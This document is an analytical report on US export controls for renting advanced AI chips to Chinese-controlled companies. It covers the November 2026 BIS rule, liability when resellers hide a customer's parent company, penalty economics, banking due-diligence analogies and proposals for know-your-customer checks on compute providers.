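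The same rule removed the AI Diffusion Rule's control on exporting the weights of certain advanced models. A developer outside China may therefore no longer need a license under that control to send a finished model to a Chinese company, but the data center that rented out the chips used to train the model may need a license under § 744.24.

### Changes in use and existing rentals

A data center must keep checking its customers after the chips arrive. If it begins to provide more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies, BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer. The owner, operator or other party making the transfer must then obtain a license, even if it had no role in importing the chips. BIS's authority to treat a change of customer as a transfer is in dispute, but a data center that wants to keep buying Nvidia chips has good reason to comply.

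A new contract is only one way to cross the limit:

- A restricted company increases its rental from 700 to 800 H100s, or from 11.1 million TPP to 12.7 million.
- A Chinese company buys a customer that already rents 2,000 chips.
- The data center replaces a restricted company's 700 H100s with the same number of faster chips.

A check at the start of the contract would miss all of these changes. The sales department knows about the larger order, but the acquisition may appear only in foreign business news, and the technicians who replace the chips may not know who owns the customer. The data center therefore needs to combine its records of who owns the customer with a current count of TPP.

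BIS gave data centers that were already serving restricted companies 90 days from November 19, 2026, so the deadline is February 17, 2027. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer emphasizes that a data center must have the license by then, not just have applied for it. A data center that applies in January and hasn't heard back by the deadline would have to stop the service or risk the "future export restrictions" that BIS threatens.

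The 90-day provision does not define a "significant volume" of computing power. WilmerHale infers that BIS means more than 12 million TPP, and Katten and Jones Day also describe the deadline that way. This is the most natural reading, because it would be strange to require a license for an old rental of 500 H100s but not for a new one.

Hardware suppliers have a separate, shorter transition. A shipment already on its way on November 19 could continue under the old rules if the supplier completed it by December 19.

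### The exception for recommender systems

Under § 744.24, a data center can provide any amount of computing power to a restricted company if the company uses it only for a "commercial recommender system". BIS defines this as an AI tool exclusively designed and used to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content. A system that chooses the next video in an app or suggests shoes to an online shopper can qualify. BIS says such systems do not pose the same threat to national security as advanced AI models.

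The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS online, including the customer, the amount of computing power and the checks it has made, according to Katten. A system that generates new text, images, audio, video or software does not qualify for the exception. This matters for companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, which use AI both to recommend things and to generate content. A company that uses a cluster for video recommendations by day and trains a chatbot on it at night loses the exception.

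The two uses are hard to distinguish from outside because both involve training neural networks on the same kinds of chips. A data center that rents bare servers would have to rely mostly on the customer's description. It could ask for evidence of what the software is for and how much computing power the recommendations need. It should be suspicious, for example, if a customer requests 20,000 new chips to recommend products in a small online shop.

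Katten also found an apparent contradiction. The regulation exempts recommender systems, but the preamble indicates that data centers serving them may continue for 90 days and then need a license. If the two do conflict, the regulation should prevail, but Katten advises companies to confirm that the exception is available before relying on it.

### The five countries and the United Arab Emirates

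Since November 19, a supplier has also needed a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of these countries. BIS considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. This requirement, in § 742.6 of the EAR, applies regardless of who will use the chips or how many there are. A Malaysian company that sells a single H100 server to another Malaysian company may need a license even if both use their chips only for medical research.

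The requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, but the supplier must then report its shipments to BIS by the first business day of the following month. For other buyers, BIS decides case by case and considers the country's export controls and its cooperation with BIS, according to Katten. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

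The US exclusion gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones in these five countries, but it doesn't exempt them from § 744.24. The table shows how the two requirements combine when a shipment is made after the rule took effect, the supplier knows who the customers will be, and no other exception applies.

| Shipment | License under § 744.24 for the data center's use? | License under § 742.6 for the country? |
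|---|---|---|
| 3,000 H100s to a Norwegian company with no restricted customers | No | No |
| 3,000 H100s to a Norwegian company that will rent 1,000 to a Chinese company | Yes | No |
| 500 H100s to a Malaysian company with only Malaysian customers | No | Yes |
| 3,000 H100s to a US company's data center in Malaysia, with 1,000 for a Chinese company | Yes | No, if the supplier files the reports |
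| 3,000 H100s to a Singapore company's data center in Malaysia, with 1,000 for a Chinese company | Yes | Yes |

BIS's summary of the rule names only the five countries. Holland & Knight adds the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and says the rule imposes a new license requirement there, with an exception for approved companies. An earlier BIS rule, published on July 14, 2026, already contained almost the same arrangement for the UAE. According to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*, that rule moved the country into a more favorable group but kept the license requirement for advanced chips, except for approved recipients.

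The approved recipients include UAE government agencies and eight US companies, among them Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Two UAE companies, G42 and Core42, have temporary approval. Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* says this approval will expire on April 6, 2027, unless BIS acts. Most other buyers in the UAE therefore need a license, as Holland & Knight says, but the requirement doesn't seem to be new. The November rule may have restated it while removing the AI Diffusion Rule's text. The separate control in § 744.24 also applies in the UAE, so an approved company can still need a license to rent chips to a Chinese customer.

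### Rentals and questions outside the rule

A restricted company can still rent chips inside the United States without a license under § 744.24. It can also rent up to 757 H100s abroad, or chips that the EAR do not cover. The covered classifications exclude many weaker chips, which a company could rent in large numbers for less demanding work.

Neither § 744.24 nor its notes requires data centers to regularly send BIS a list of their customers. BIS will receive some names in license applications and in reports on recommender systems, but it will have to ask for the rest. A data center that believes it has no restricted customers may never contact BIS, even if one of its resellers has rented 5,000 chips to a company with a hidden Chinese parent.

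BIS can use an "is informed" letter to tell a company that it needs a license to send specified items to a certain recipient or destination, because BIS sees an unacceptable risk that the items will be put to a restricted data center use. The supplier then can't defend an unlicensed shipment by saying that its own checks found nothing wrong. A letter can stop the next shipment to a suspicious data center, but only after BIS has identified that data center as suspicious.

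As of November 27, the Bureau of Industry and Security's home page, *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, linked to instructions for the reports that companies must file to use the exclusions, with a warning that the instructions may change. The instructions help with paperwork but not with the harder questions about combining customers, linking sites or providing models. No amendment or lawsuit appears to have followed by December 1, 2026.

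BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and can revise the rule afterward. Existing data centers need their licenses 29 days after comments close, so many will have to decide which customers to count before BIS responds.

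## Who is liable when a reseller's customer is a restricted company?

More than one company can be liable for the same unlicensed rental. The provision each company broke determines what BIS has to prove against it, and under some provisions good faith is no defense.

### Liability with and without knowledge

BIS can generally impose a civil penalty without showing that a company was at fault. A federal appeals court accepted this strict liability standard in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), under an earlier export law, and BIS still applies it. An honest mistake can reduce the penalty but doesn't prevent one.

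Suppose the server builder in the invented case ships without a license in December 2026 because it believes the buyer's parent company is American. If the parent is actually Singaporean, the builder has violated the new license requirement for Malaysia, even if the buyer forged the documents.

Section 744.24 is more forgiving because a supplier needs a license only if it has knowledge of the restricted use. The older control on chips "for an entity" also depends on knowledge. A builder that checked the Owner carefully and had no reason to suspect the Subsidiary has violated neither. But a builder that suspected the truth and chose not to ask may still have knowledge in the legal sense. License exceptions are standing permissions that often let companies ship controlled goods without applying for a license, but National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) finds none for § 744.24.

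Criminal liability requires more. Prosecutors must show that the person acted willfully, which roughly means knowing that the conduct was unlawful.

A company can also be liable for someone else's violation, because the EAR forbid causing, aiding or permitting one. This matters for middlemen, who often ship nothing themselves. If the Reseller knows who the Parent is and prepares documents that hide the Parent's identity from the Owner, the Reseller can be liable even though it has never handled a server.

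The law is less clear if only the Subsidiary knows the truth. The server builder, the Owner and the Reseller then lack the knowledge that § 744.24 requires, so arguably none of them has committed a violation that the Subsidiary could have caused. BIS would probably rely on the EAR's separate ban on acts intended to evade the rules, or argue that the Subsidiary made the transfer itself.

General Prohibition Ten is the provision with the widest reach. It bars anyone from buying, storing, using, financing, servicing or otherwise dealing with an item while knowing that a violation connected with it has occurred or is about to occur. In May 2025 BIS cited this prohibition when it warned companies around the world against using Huawei's Ascend AI chips, which it thought Huawei had probably obtained in breach of US rules.

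Suppose the builder shipped the thousand H100s in 2025 without a license, knowing that they were for the Parent. Once the Landlord learns this, it may commit a violation by keeping the servers in its building. A technician who repairs them or a bank that refinances them runs the same risk. A company that reports its own violation proves that it knows of the violation, so it has to ask BIS for permission to keep using the equipment.

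### Maximum penalties

Under ECRA, the maximum civil penalty for each violation is the greater of twice the transaction's value or $300,000 adjusted for inflation, which was about $374,000 in 2025. A willful violation can bring a fine of $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a company from taking part in exports of US goods.

For large clusters, the maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction. At Megaspeed's price of about $30,500 per chip, a thousand H100s cost $30.5 million, so the maximum for shipping them is about $61 million. The maximum for renting them out is less certain. If BIS treats the rental as an in-country transfer of the servers, it could value the transaction at either the price of the servers or the rent. A year's rent at $2 per chip-hour is about $17.5 million, which would make the maximum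 about $35 million.

*Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), a commentary from the think tank CSIS, finds that penalties for export violations are rising while the government is doing less to train companies in the rules. Pending legislation could raise the fines further.

### Liability for whoever holds the hardware

WilmerHale reads the November 2026 license requirement as covering anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it. An investor that buys a working data center from its first owner would therefore need a license before renting 758 H100s to a restricted company.

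In the Malaysian case, this clearly includes the Owner. The Landlord houses the servers but can't log in to them or choose who uses them, so BIS would have difficulty holding it responsible for a change of customer. The Reseller's position is less clear, because it owns no hardware but chose to rent to the Subsidiary. According to the National Law Review, the duty to get a license can also fall on an "other party making the transfer", which could well describe the Reseller.

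If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) pursues the Owner, it has to show that the Owner knew about the Subsidiary. The presumption of knowledge in § 744.24 covers a data center that won't answer its supplier, but apparently not a reseller that won't answer the data center. Still, BIS says in its summary that data centers must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers. An Owner that kept renting to a Reseller that refused to answer would risk a finding of willful blindness.

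BIS asks companies to disclose past shipments covered by the 50 percent reading, but a company may hesitate if it believed the shipments were lawful and thinks a court might agree. Disclosure can reduce a penalty, but it can also trigger General Prohibition Ten for everyone who deals with the hardware. Katten advises companies to talk to a lawyer before they disclose anything.

Waiting to disclose a violation can also be expensive, as Extreme Networks, a US maker of networking equipment, found in October 2026. It had sold equipment to a Russian defense manufacturer mostly owned by a sanctioned entity. Legal 500's *Too Late For A Declination* (2026) says the company reported the sales to the Justice Department only because the press was about to reveal them. The department reduced the fine but would not give the company a declination, a formal decision not to prosecute. The Treasury Department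 treated the same report as voluntary, and Extreme Networks paid about $2.02 million in total. Reporters have already traced many rentals in Southeast Asia, so some cloud companies may have little time left to get full credit for disclosing theirs.

### What Microsoft and SAP failed to see

US agencies have penalized two large software companies over customers they reached through resellers. Both cases mainly concern sanctions, which the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) enforces. Sanctions can prohibit a service itself, so OFAC did not have to show that anyone had exported a controlled item.

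OFAC (2023) found 1,339 apparent violations by Microsoft between 2012 and 2019. Most involved sanctioned Russian companies or customers in Crimea. Microsoft's Russian subsidiary helped partner firms find customers and negotiate bulk sales. Each partner signed the contracts with its customers and collected the money, and Microsoft's Irish subsidiary billed the partner once a year. In some sales programs, Microsoft never obtained complete or accurate information about the final customers.

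Microsoft also missed sanctioned customers even when it had their names. Its screening system did not combine addresses, names and tax numbers from different databases. It overlooked unlisted companies owned by sanctioned persons, and names written in Cyrillic or Chinese. When OFAC added names to its sanctions list, Microsoft often did not recheck existing customers in time.

Some Microsoft employees in Russia deliberately evaded the company's customer checks. After Microsoft rejected a subsidiary of Stroygazmontazh, a sanctioned oil and gas company, they placed its orders under a pseudonym. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) release *Microsoft To Pay Over $3.3m In Total Combined Civil Penalties* (2023) describes seven deals with two organizations on the Entity List, one of which builds warships for the Russian navy. Unlisted affiliates of the warship builder added licenses for it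 to their own agreements, and employees ordered software for the other organization in the names of unlisted parties. BIS alleged that the Russian employees had *caused* another Microsoft subsidiary to make the deals. The same theory could apply to a reseller that deceives a data center.

SAP, a German business software company, had more warning. According to OFAC (2021), resellers in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, Germany and Malaysia sold its software to companies that supplied users in Iran. SAP called these companies "pass-through entities". Internal audits had warned since 2006 that SAP was not checking the IP addresses of people who downloaded its software, but it did not start screening downloads by location until 2015. Some resellers advertised their Iranian business on their websites, and whistleblowers told SAP about Iranian front companies.

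SAP had also bought several US cloud companies, some of which had no sanctions controls. SAP knew this from its own checks before and after the purchases but let the companies keep operating separately. The Department of Justice's *SAP Admits to Thousands of Illegal Exports of its Software Products* says these companies gave about 2,360 users in Iran access to US-based cloud services.

| | Microsoft, 2023 | SAP, 2021 |
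|---|---|---|
| Sales in OFAC's case | $12.1 million | $3.7 million |
| Maximum penalty in OFAC's case | $404.6 million | $56.0 million |
| OFAC's settlement | $2.98 million | $2.13 million |
| OFAC's settlement as a share of sales | 25 percent | 58 percent |
| Total owed to all US agencies | $3.33 million | More than $8 million |

SAP's total includes $5.14 million in illegal gains that it gave up under its agreement with the Justice Department. OFAC treated its settlement as paid because SAP paid more to the other two agencies. SAP spent more than $27 million to improve its controls, over three times the penalties.

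OFAC halved its starting figure for Microsoft but raised SAP's from $1.32 million to $2.13 million. SAP's failure to act on years of audits and complaints probably explains much of the difference. Both companies had reported their own violations, which is one reason the settlements were far below the maximum.

The two cases are good evidence that a supplier can't avoid liability by selling through someone else. They are weaker precedents for renting out chips, because § 744.24 depends on a transfer of hardware. The large suppliers at the top of the chain paid the penalties, and the agencies' announcements mention none for any reseller.

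### Four ways to assign responsibility

Penalties work best against a company that can easily find out whether a customer is restricted, can afford to pay, and is subject to a court's jurisdiction. In the Malaysian case, no company meets all three conditions.

| Firm | Cost of learning about the Parent | Ability to pay | Reach of a US court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server builder | High, because two firms stand between it and the Subsidiary | High | Direct |
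| Owner | Moderate, if its contract gives it access to the Reseller's records | About $30 million in servers | Weak, but the Owner needs US chips |
| Reseller | Low, because it can demand ownership papers before it signs | Low | Weak |
| Subsidiary | None | Depends on the Parent | Weak |

Under one model, the upstream seller is liable for everyone below it in the supply chain. The server builder is able to pay a large penalty and could refuse to sell the Owner more machines. But the Subsidiary might not become the Reseller's customer until a year after the sale, and the builder has no contract with the Reseller. To avoid liability, the builder might stop selling to small foreign cloud companies, including those with no restricted customers.

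A limited version avoids this problem by making the seller vouch only for facts it can check at the time of sale. BIS uses this approach for some chip exports to China. Its January rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires the exporter to certify that the recipient "has demonstrated sufficient security procedures". The exporter can inspect those procedures before shipping, when the recipient's future customers are still unknown and can't be checked.

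If each company instead answers only for its own customer, the duty to identify the Subsidiary falls on the Reseller. The Reseller can do this most easily, because it can refuse to open the account until it sees a chart of the whole corporate group. The builder checks a Singapore company, the Owner checks a Philippine one, and neither finds a problem. The Reseller, which has the fewest assets, is then the only firm responsible for the restricted customer. A Chinese company could exploit this by looking for a careless reseller or setting one up.

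Duties can also pass down by contract. The builder requires the Owner to check its customers, and the Owner requires the Reseller to do the same and share the results with the firms above it. But a contract binds only the firms that sign it. If the Reseller lies, the Owner can sue it for whatever money it has, but the builder has no claim against it. If a second reseller omits the clause from its contract, the duties don't pass to the firms below it.

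The last model makes only the data center operator, here the Owner, liable. The Owner can disconnect a customer within minutes and knows how many chips each one is renting. Adding another reseller wouldn't reduce its liability. But the Owner still depends on the Reseller to learn about the Parent, and the Reseller may want to keep its client list secret. The builder would also have no reason to ask whether the Owner was a shell company. Because a US court can't easily collect from the Owner, the government would mostly have to threaten its supply of chips, which would involve the seller again.

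The best arrangement for the Malaysian chain is probably to make the Owner liable, require it to obtain the Reseller's customer records, and leave the builder with a limited duty. The Owner would then want to see the Subsidiary's papers, whatever the Reseller preferred. Strict liability would be harsh on an Owner deceived by forged papers, but BIS could reduce the penalty for companies that made reasonable checks.

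The November 2026 rule partly follows this arrangement. The builder must examine how the Owner checks its customers, and the Owner needs its own license if the use changes. But the Owner is liable only if it has knowledge, so it still has some reason not to investigate the Reseller closely. The Reseller's own liability depends on whether renting out someone else's servers can count as a transfer.

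### Contracts and Nvidia's limits

Contracts can fill some of these gaps before BIS or a court does. Katten recommends that data centers ban resale to restricted companies and ask customers to state what they will use the chips for, including whether they will train models. It also advises lenders to treat export violations as a possible default. A bank could then demand early repayment from a data center that served a restricted company without a license.

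In the Malaysian case, the Owner could require the Reseller to name each customer's ultimate parent before giving that customer access. It could also have the Subsidiary sign an agreement directly with the Owner, because otherwise the Owner has no contract to enforce against the Subsidiary.

The Owner might ask the Reseller for an indemnity, a promise to cover any penalty, but BIS could still penalize the Owner. If the penalty were $35 million and the Reseller had $5 million, the Owner would have to pay at least $30 million itself. Audit rights are more useful because they can prevent the violation. But an Owner that has the right to inspect the Reseller's records and ignores an obvious warning will find it hard to claim ignorance, as SAP found after its own audits.

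Nvidia can impose conditions that a small cloud company could not. According to a Financial Times report summarized by Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's sales and regional teams verbally told cloud partners worldwide to provide at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese firms. The demand applies only to new deals, and Nvidia has neither confirmed nor denied it. Because the instruction was verbal, a partner may have nothing in writing about how to count customers or what happens if it misses the threshold.

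Nvidia also keeps a list of approved buyers and has cut the number of them in Asia by more than half. This makes it harder for a new company to buy servers for a hidden customer, but it reportedly also led more Chinese groups to lease chips, possibly instead of buying them.

The 51 percent limit would help a partner stay under BIS's 50 percent test for chips "for an entity". It does much less to keep a partner below the limit in § 744.24. If a partner has 10,000 H100s in one data center, Nvidia's condition would let it rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies:

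4,900 × 15,832 = 77,576,800

That is more than six times the 12 million TPP limit. If the partner instead has its chips at two sites, it could rent all 4,900 chips at the smaller site to a single Chinese company. The partner would still meet Nvidia's condition for its business as a whole, but the Chinese company would be the only user of the smaller site, so BIS could say the chips there were for that company.

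Resellers also complicate any such quota. The Owner's only customer is a Philippine company, so if Nvidia looked only at direct customers, it would count all of the Owner's business as non-Chinese, even though the Subsidiary uses every chip.

A private quota can still take effect faster than a government penalty because Nvidia doesn't need to prove a violation before it refuses to sell. Nvidia has warned buyers that the Remote Access Security Act could create legal risks for them and for Nvidia itself, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*. It has also set up a committee to oversee export compliance. But Nvidia earns money from every sale, and Megaspeed was its largest customer in Southeast Asia before Nvidia stopped selling to it. Nvidia's limits can therefore usefully supplement public enforcement, but they are a poor substitute for it.

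### When a violation is profitable

A penalty deters a company only if the expected loss is greater than the profit from breaking the rule. Suppose the Reseller pays the Owner $2.00 per chip-hour for the thousand H100s. A permitted customer would pay the Reseller $2.10, but the Subsidiary offers $2.40 because it has fewer places to go. A thousand chips running for a year provide 8.76 million chip-hours, so the Reseller's profits are:

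Permitted customer: 8.76 million × $0.10 ≈ $0.9 million

Subsidiary: 8.76 million × $0.40 ≈ $3.5 million

By choosing the Subsidiary, the Reseller earns about $2.6 million more. The contract is worth about $21 million, so the maximum civil penalty would be about $42 million if BIS used the rent as the transaction's value. But the Reseller has only $5 million in assets and can't lose more than that. If there is a 20 percent chance that US authorities discover the violation and collect the money, its expected penalty is:

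20% × $5 million = $1 million

The violation is profitable, because the expected penalty would exceed the extra profit only if US authorities had a better than even chance of success. Raising the legal maximum wouldn't change this, because the Reseller can't pay the existing one.

The result changes if the Reseller could also lose future supply. Suppose it also earns $3 million a year from lawful customers and would lose this business for five years if cloud companies stopped dealing with it. Its possible loss rises from $5 million to $20 million, and its expected loss at the same 20 percent chance is $4 million. A chance of about 13 percent would now be enough to deter it.

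| Invented reseller | Possible loss | Expected loss at 20 percent | Extra profit | Does the violation pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm that only faces a fine | $5 million | $1 million | $2.6 million | Yes |
| Small firm that also loses five years of business | $20 million | $4 million | $2.6 million | No |
| Large firm that pays the maximum fine | $42 million | $8.4 million | $2.6 million | No |
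| New company formed for one contract | $0.1 million | $0.02 million | $2.6 million | Yes |

If the chance of a penalty is 20 percent, the large firm is deterred only if it expects the penalty to exceed about $13 million, a little under a third of the maximum. Microsoft's OFAC settlement was about a quarter of the value of its sales. At that rate, the large firm would pay about $5.2 million, and its expected loss would again be only about $1 million. A reseller that broke the rule deliberately and didn't report itself should expect a higher rate than Microsoft's, but the rate would have to be about two and a half times as high to deter the large firm.

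The threat of losing supply doesn't deter a company formed for one contract, because it has no later business to lose. The threat of prison might deter the person who really runs the company, if US authorities could identify and arrest them.

The government also has less control over a reseller's supply than over a data center's. BIS can put a company on the Entity List, but the list mainly restricts the supply of hardware, software and technology. If the Owner were listed, it would have trouble replacing its servers. The Reseller never buys servers, and under BIS's 2009 reasoning the Owner could keep renting to it without exporting anything, even if the Reseller were listed. But the Owner would probably stop to protect its own supply of chips.

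## Does checking a customer's customers work?

Like the Owner, banks have long served foreign firms whose own clients they don't know. Most proposals for customer checks in the cloud borrow from banking rules, so banks' experience is the best evidence available on how such checks perform. It suggests that the checks are more useful for helping investigators trace hidden customers than for keeping them out.

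### How a US bank serves another bank's clients

Suppose a company in Manila wants to pay a supplier in Texas in dollars. Its Philippine bank has no US branch, so it holds an account at a US bank, called a correspondent account, and instructs the US bank to pay the supplier from it. The US bank has then moved money for a company that is not its customer. A smaller Philippine bank may also send its clients' payments through the same account, which is called nesting. Large international banks typically hold accounts for thousands of foreign banks, according to *Guidance on correspondent banking services* (2016) by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering.

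| Banking | Cloud computing | The Malaysian case |
|---|---|---|
| US bank | Cloud provider | The Owner |
| Foreign bank with an account there | Reseller | The Reseller |
| Smaller bank that pays through the foreign bank | Second reseller | None |
| The foreign bank's client | The reseller's customer | The Subsidiary |
| Whoever controls that client | The customer's parent company | The Parent |

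Only the foreign bank gives instructions on an ordinary correspondent account, but the bank's clients can use a "payable-through" account themselves, for example by writing checks on it. Renting chips is closer to the payable-through account, because the Subsidiary's users log in to the Owner's machines directly.

### What banks must find out

FATF does not require a bank to investigate its customer's customers. The US bank must instead examine who owns the foreign bank, what kinds of clients it serves, how well its home country supervises it, and whether an independent auditor reviews its controls. For a risky relationship, the US bank might also interview the foreign bank's compliance officers or visit its offices.

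The US bank then monitors payments. If a payment looks unusual, the bank can ask the foreign bank about the client behind it, including the client's parent company, beneficial owners and source of money. The US bank must also understand any nesting the foreign bank discloses and look for undisclosed nesting.

The standard is stricter for payable-through accounts. The US bank needs procedures to identify the ultimate user, and must satisfy itself that the foreign bank has checked the clients with direct access and can provide their details on request. In the Malaysian case, this standard would let the Reseller do the checking, but the Owner would have to be able to get the Subsidiary's name and ownership papers.

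US rules are similar. FFIEC's *Due Diligence Programs for Correspondent Accounts for Foreign Financial Institutions*, part of a manual for US bank examiners, confirms that there is "no general requirement" to check a foreign bank's customers. But US banks must take extra steps with some foreign banks, such as those with an offshore license or a license from a country the Treasury has singled out for money laundering. In these cases, the US bank must try to find out whether other foreign banks use the account. If the foreign bank's shares are not publicly traded, the US bank must also identify every owner with at least 10 percent.

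The November 2026 rule resembles this system at the top of the chain, because the chip seller examines how the data center checks its customers instead of checking each customer itself. But the rule has no equivalent of the payable-through standard. An equivalent would specify exactly what the Owner must be able to get from the Reseller.

### Demanding records and excluding a bank

The US Treasury Secretary or Attorney General can subpoena records from a foreign bank with a US correspondent account, including records kept abroad, for investigations such as those into crimes or money laundering. If the foreign bank refuses and does not win a challenge in a US court, the US bank holding the account has 10 business days after the government gives notice to end the relationship, according to FFIEC's *Summons or Subpoena of Foreign Bank Records*. It faces a penalty of up to $25,000 for each day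 it is late. The US bank must also keep a record of someone in the United States who has agreed to accept legal papers for the foreign bank.

This system could work well for a foreign reseller that rents from a US cloud provider. The reseller would have to name its customers or lose its account, and investigators would not need to wait for another government's help. The 2024 proposal did not make keeping the account depend on answering a records request. The system would not have helped with the Malaysian cluster, where the Owner is not American either.

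Under section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, the Treasury can go further and exclude a foreign bank, or a whole country, from US correspondent accounts. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) excluded the Cambodian Huione Group this way in *Imposition of Special Measure Regarding Huione Group as a Foreign Financial Institution* (2025). US banks must also guard against Huione gaining access indirectly through other foreign banks' accounts.

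A more recent case shows why FinCEN sometimes prefers to exclude a bank rather than require better records. FinCEN's *Proposal of Special Measure Regarding Banque Misr UAE as a Financial Institution* (2026) identified 103 suspected Iranian front companies that had moved about $1.8 billion through accounts at the bank's branches in the United Arab Emirates between January 2024 and June 2026. The branches reached the dollar system through three US correspondent accounts. FinCEN considered requiring US banks to record who sent each payment, but concluded that this would fail because the records would name the front companies.

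A cloud provider that records the name of a Singapore subsidiary has the same difficulty. Such records would still be more useful to BIS than they were to FinCEN, which already knew what kind of customers the bank had. BIS often doesn't know which data centers serve restricted companies, and with a list of subsidiaries it would at least know whose ownership to investigate.

The Iranian payments are also the best available measure of how much gets past the checks. FinCEN counted about $9 billion of potential Iranian shadow banking through US correspondent accounts in 2024, a large sum given that banks must monitor those accounts. But FinCEN based the count on reports from US financial institutions, so much of the evidence came from that same monitoring. The figure can't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how much more Iran would have moved without the checks.

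### Posing as a suspicious customer

Three political scientists, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, tested more directly whether intermediaries check their clients. They posed as customers of firms that set up companies for other people and asked for anonymous companies, which international standards prohibit. They and their assistants used 21 invented identities, according to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Global Shell Games* (2014). Some identities resembled ordinary business people, and others fit the profile of a corrupt official, a money launderer or someone financing terrorism. Their paper, also called *Global Shell Games*, covers more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms in 182 countries.

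Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014) report in *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* that the firms became less likely to follow the rules when the customer offered to pay extra. When the email suggested corruption, fewer firms replied and compliance also fell. Some of the firms that did not reply may have been turning the customer away, which would be a good result. Mentioning international law had no significant effect.

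A later analysis, *Anonymous shell companies* by Allred, Findley and colleagues, used data from 1,639 firms in 176 countries. The researchers randomly varied whether an email mentioned international law, penalties, proper conduct or none of these. A substantial number of firms were willing to break the standards. Firms in OECD countries, which are mostly rich, complied significantly less than firms in developing countries.

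These experiments are relevant to compute because the Reseller, like the company-formation firms, has to check its customers and may be tempted to relax those checks when one like the Subsidiary offers to pay extra. The results also suggest that a provider should not trust a reseller's checks just because the reseller is in a rich country with good laws. The firms in the study also sell the shell companies that a restricted company needs to hide its identity.

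However, a firm that seemed willing by email might still have asked for a passport before it registered the company. A reseller negotiating a contract worth millions also has more time to check a customer, and more to lose, than a firm selling a cheap registration. The experiments are strong evidence that written rules don't ensure that firms check their customers, but they don't show what share of compute resellers would fail to do so.

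### What penalties changed

Banks responded when the US government began to punish them for failing to report transactions. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) says that US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Then a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports. Customers also became more evasive. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers split their money into smaller amounts across several days or banks, a practice called structuring.

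Liability can also lead a bank to drop a whole class of customers or a whole country, including innocent clients. FATF calls this "de-risking" and found that it had hurt correspondent banking in some regions. FATF also warned that de-risking can push payments into less regulated channels, where they are harder to trace.

Fear of penalties is only one cause of the withdrawal. FATF, which surveyed banks and money transfer companies in late 2015, also lists low profits, the cost of compliance, conflicting rules and damage to a bank's reputation. Another survey it cites found that some banks closed accounts purely because the accounts earned too little. FATF blames part of the problem on confusion about whether banks had to know their customers' customers, so it stated firmly that they did not. This is reasonable evidence that liability contributed to the withdrawal, but it doesn't show how much.

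A cloud provider could make the same calculation. Suppose the Owner earns a 10 percent profit on the Reseller's $17.5 million annual rent, or $1.75 million, and a penalty would cost it $35 million. The break-even chance of having to pay the penalty is:

$1.75 million ÷ $35 million = 5%

If the Owner thinks the chance is higher, it is better off dropping the Reseller, even though most such resellers would cause no trouble. If a $50,000 investigation could reduce the chance to 1 percent, the Owner would pay for it and keep the customer. But it wouldn't pay $50,000 to investigate a reseller that brings in $30,000 a year, so small resellers are the most likely to lose their suppliers.

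US banking law has a partial remedy. A US bank meets its duty to keep records of a foreign bank's owners if it obtains a certificate of ownership from that bank and renews it at least every three years. It must still investigate if it has reason to doubt the certificate. A similar safe harbor for cloud providers would make small resellers less risky to serve, but it would need the same exception. Otherwise, a provider could collect false certificates and investigate no further.

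### Proposals for customer checks on compute

In October 2023, Egan and Heim proposed a system modeled on banking, in which US compute providers would verify any customer that used more than a set amount of computation. The threshold would initially be about the amount used to train a leading model such as GPT-4. A provider would identify the customer's directors and beneficial owners, check them against government registers and ask what the computing power was for. It would also keep monitoring usage, with warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold.

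The paper deals with resellers only briefly. One possible requirement it lists is for providers to investigate "sublessors" of the computing power "where relevant". Egan and Heim also suggest rewards for whistleblowers, government spot checks on customers, and perhaps searches of the dark web for people secretly reselling large amounts of compute. They oppose a complete ban on cloud access for Chinese companies, which they think would lose US providers business and push China to develop its own supply.

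In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues propose that cloud providers secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers tell them, and cut off customers who break the rules. They point out that governments already use private companies this way, for example by requiring airlines to verify passengers' identities and sometimes refuse them boarding. They also want providers to identify domestic customers that train the largest models, whereas Biden's executive order covered only foreign customers. They focus on companies that own and operate data centers, so a reseller with no machines of its own would probably count as a customer and not have a provider's duties.

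*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes stricter controls. Above a threshold, providers would refuse service to anyone they had not verified and log all use under "unique user identities". Regulators would inspect the logs and customer records. This would stop a reseller from putting all its clients on one account only if "user" means the final user. If it means the account holder, the logs would show only the reseller's name.

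In 2026, Avellar and Grunewald proposed checking buyers earlier, when the chips are sold. Exporters would investigate high-risk buyers more thoroughly and send BIS a standard form confirming that they had verified the beneficial owners and resolved any red flags. This would make it harder for a shell company to buy servers, but an accurate form about the Owner could still leave out the Reseller and the Subsidiary.

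| Proposal | Who checks | What it would mean for the Reseller |
|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim | The compute provider | The Owner investigates it "where relevant" |
| Heim and colleagues | The data center's operator | Probably the Owner's customer, with no duties of its own |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | The cloud provider, with inspections by regulators | May have to give each client a separate identity |
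| Avellar and Grunewald | The chip exporter | No direct check, because it buys no chips |

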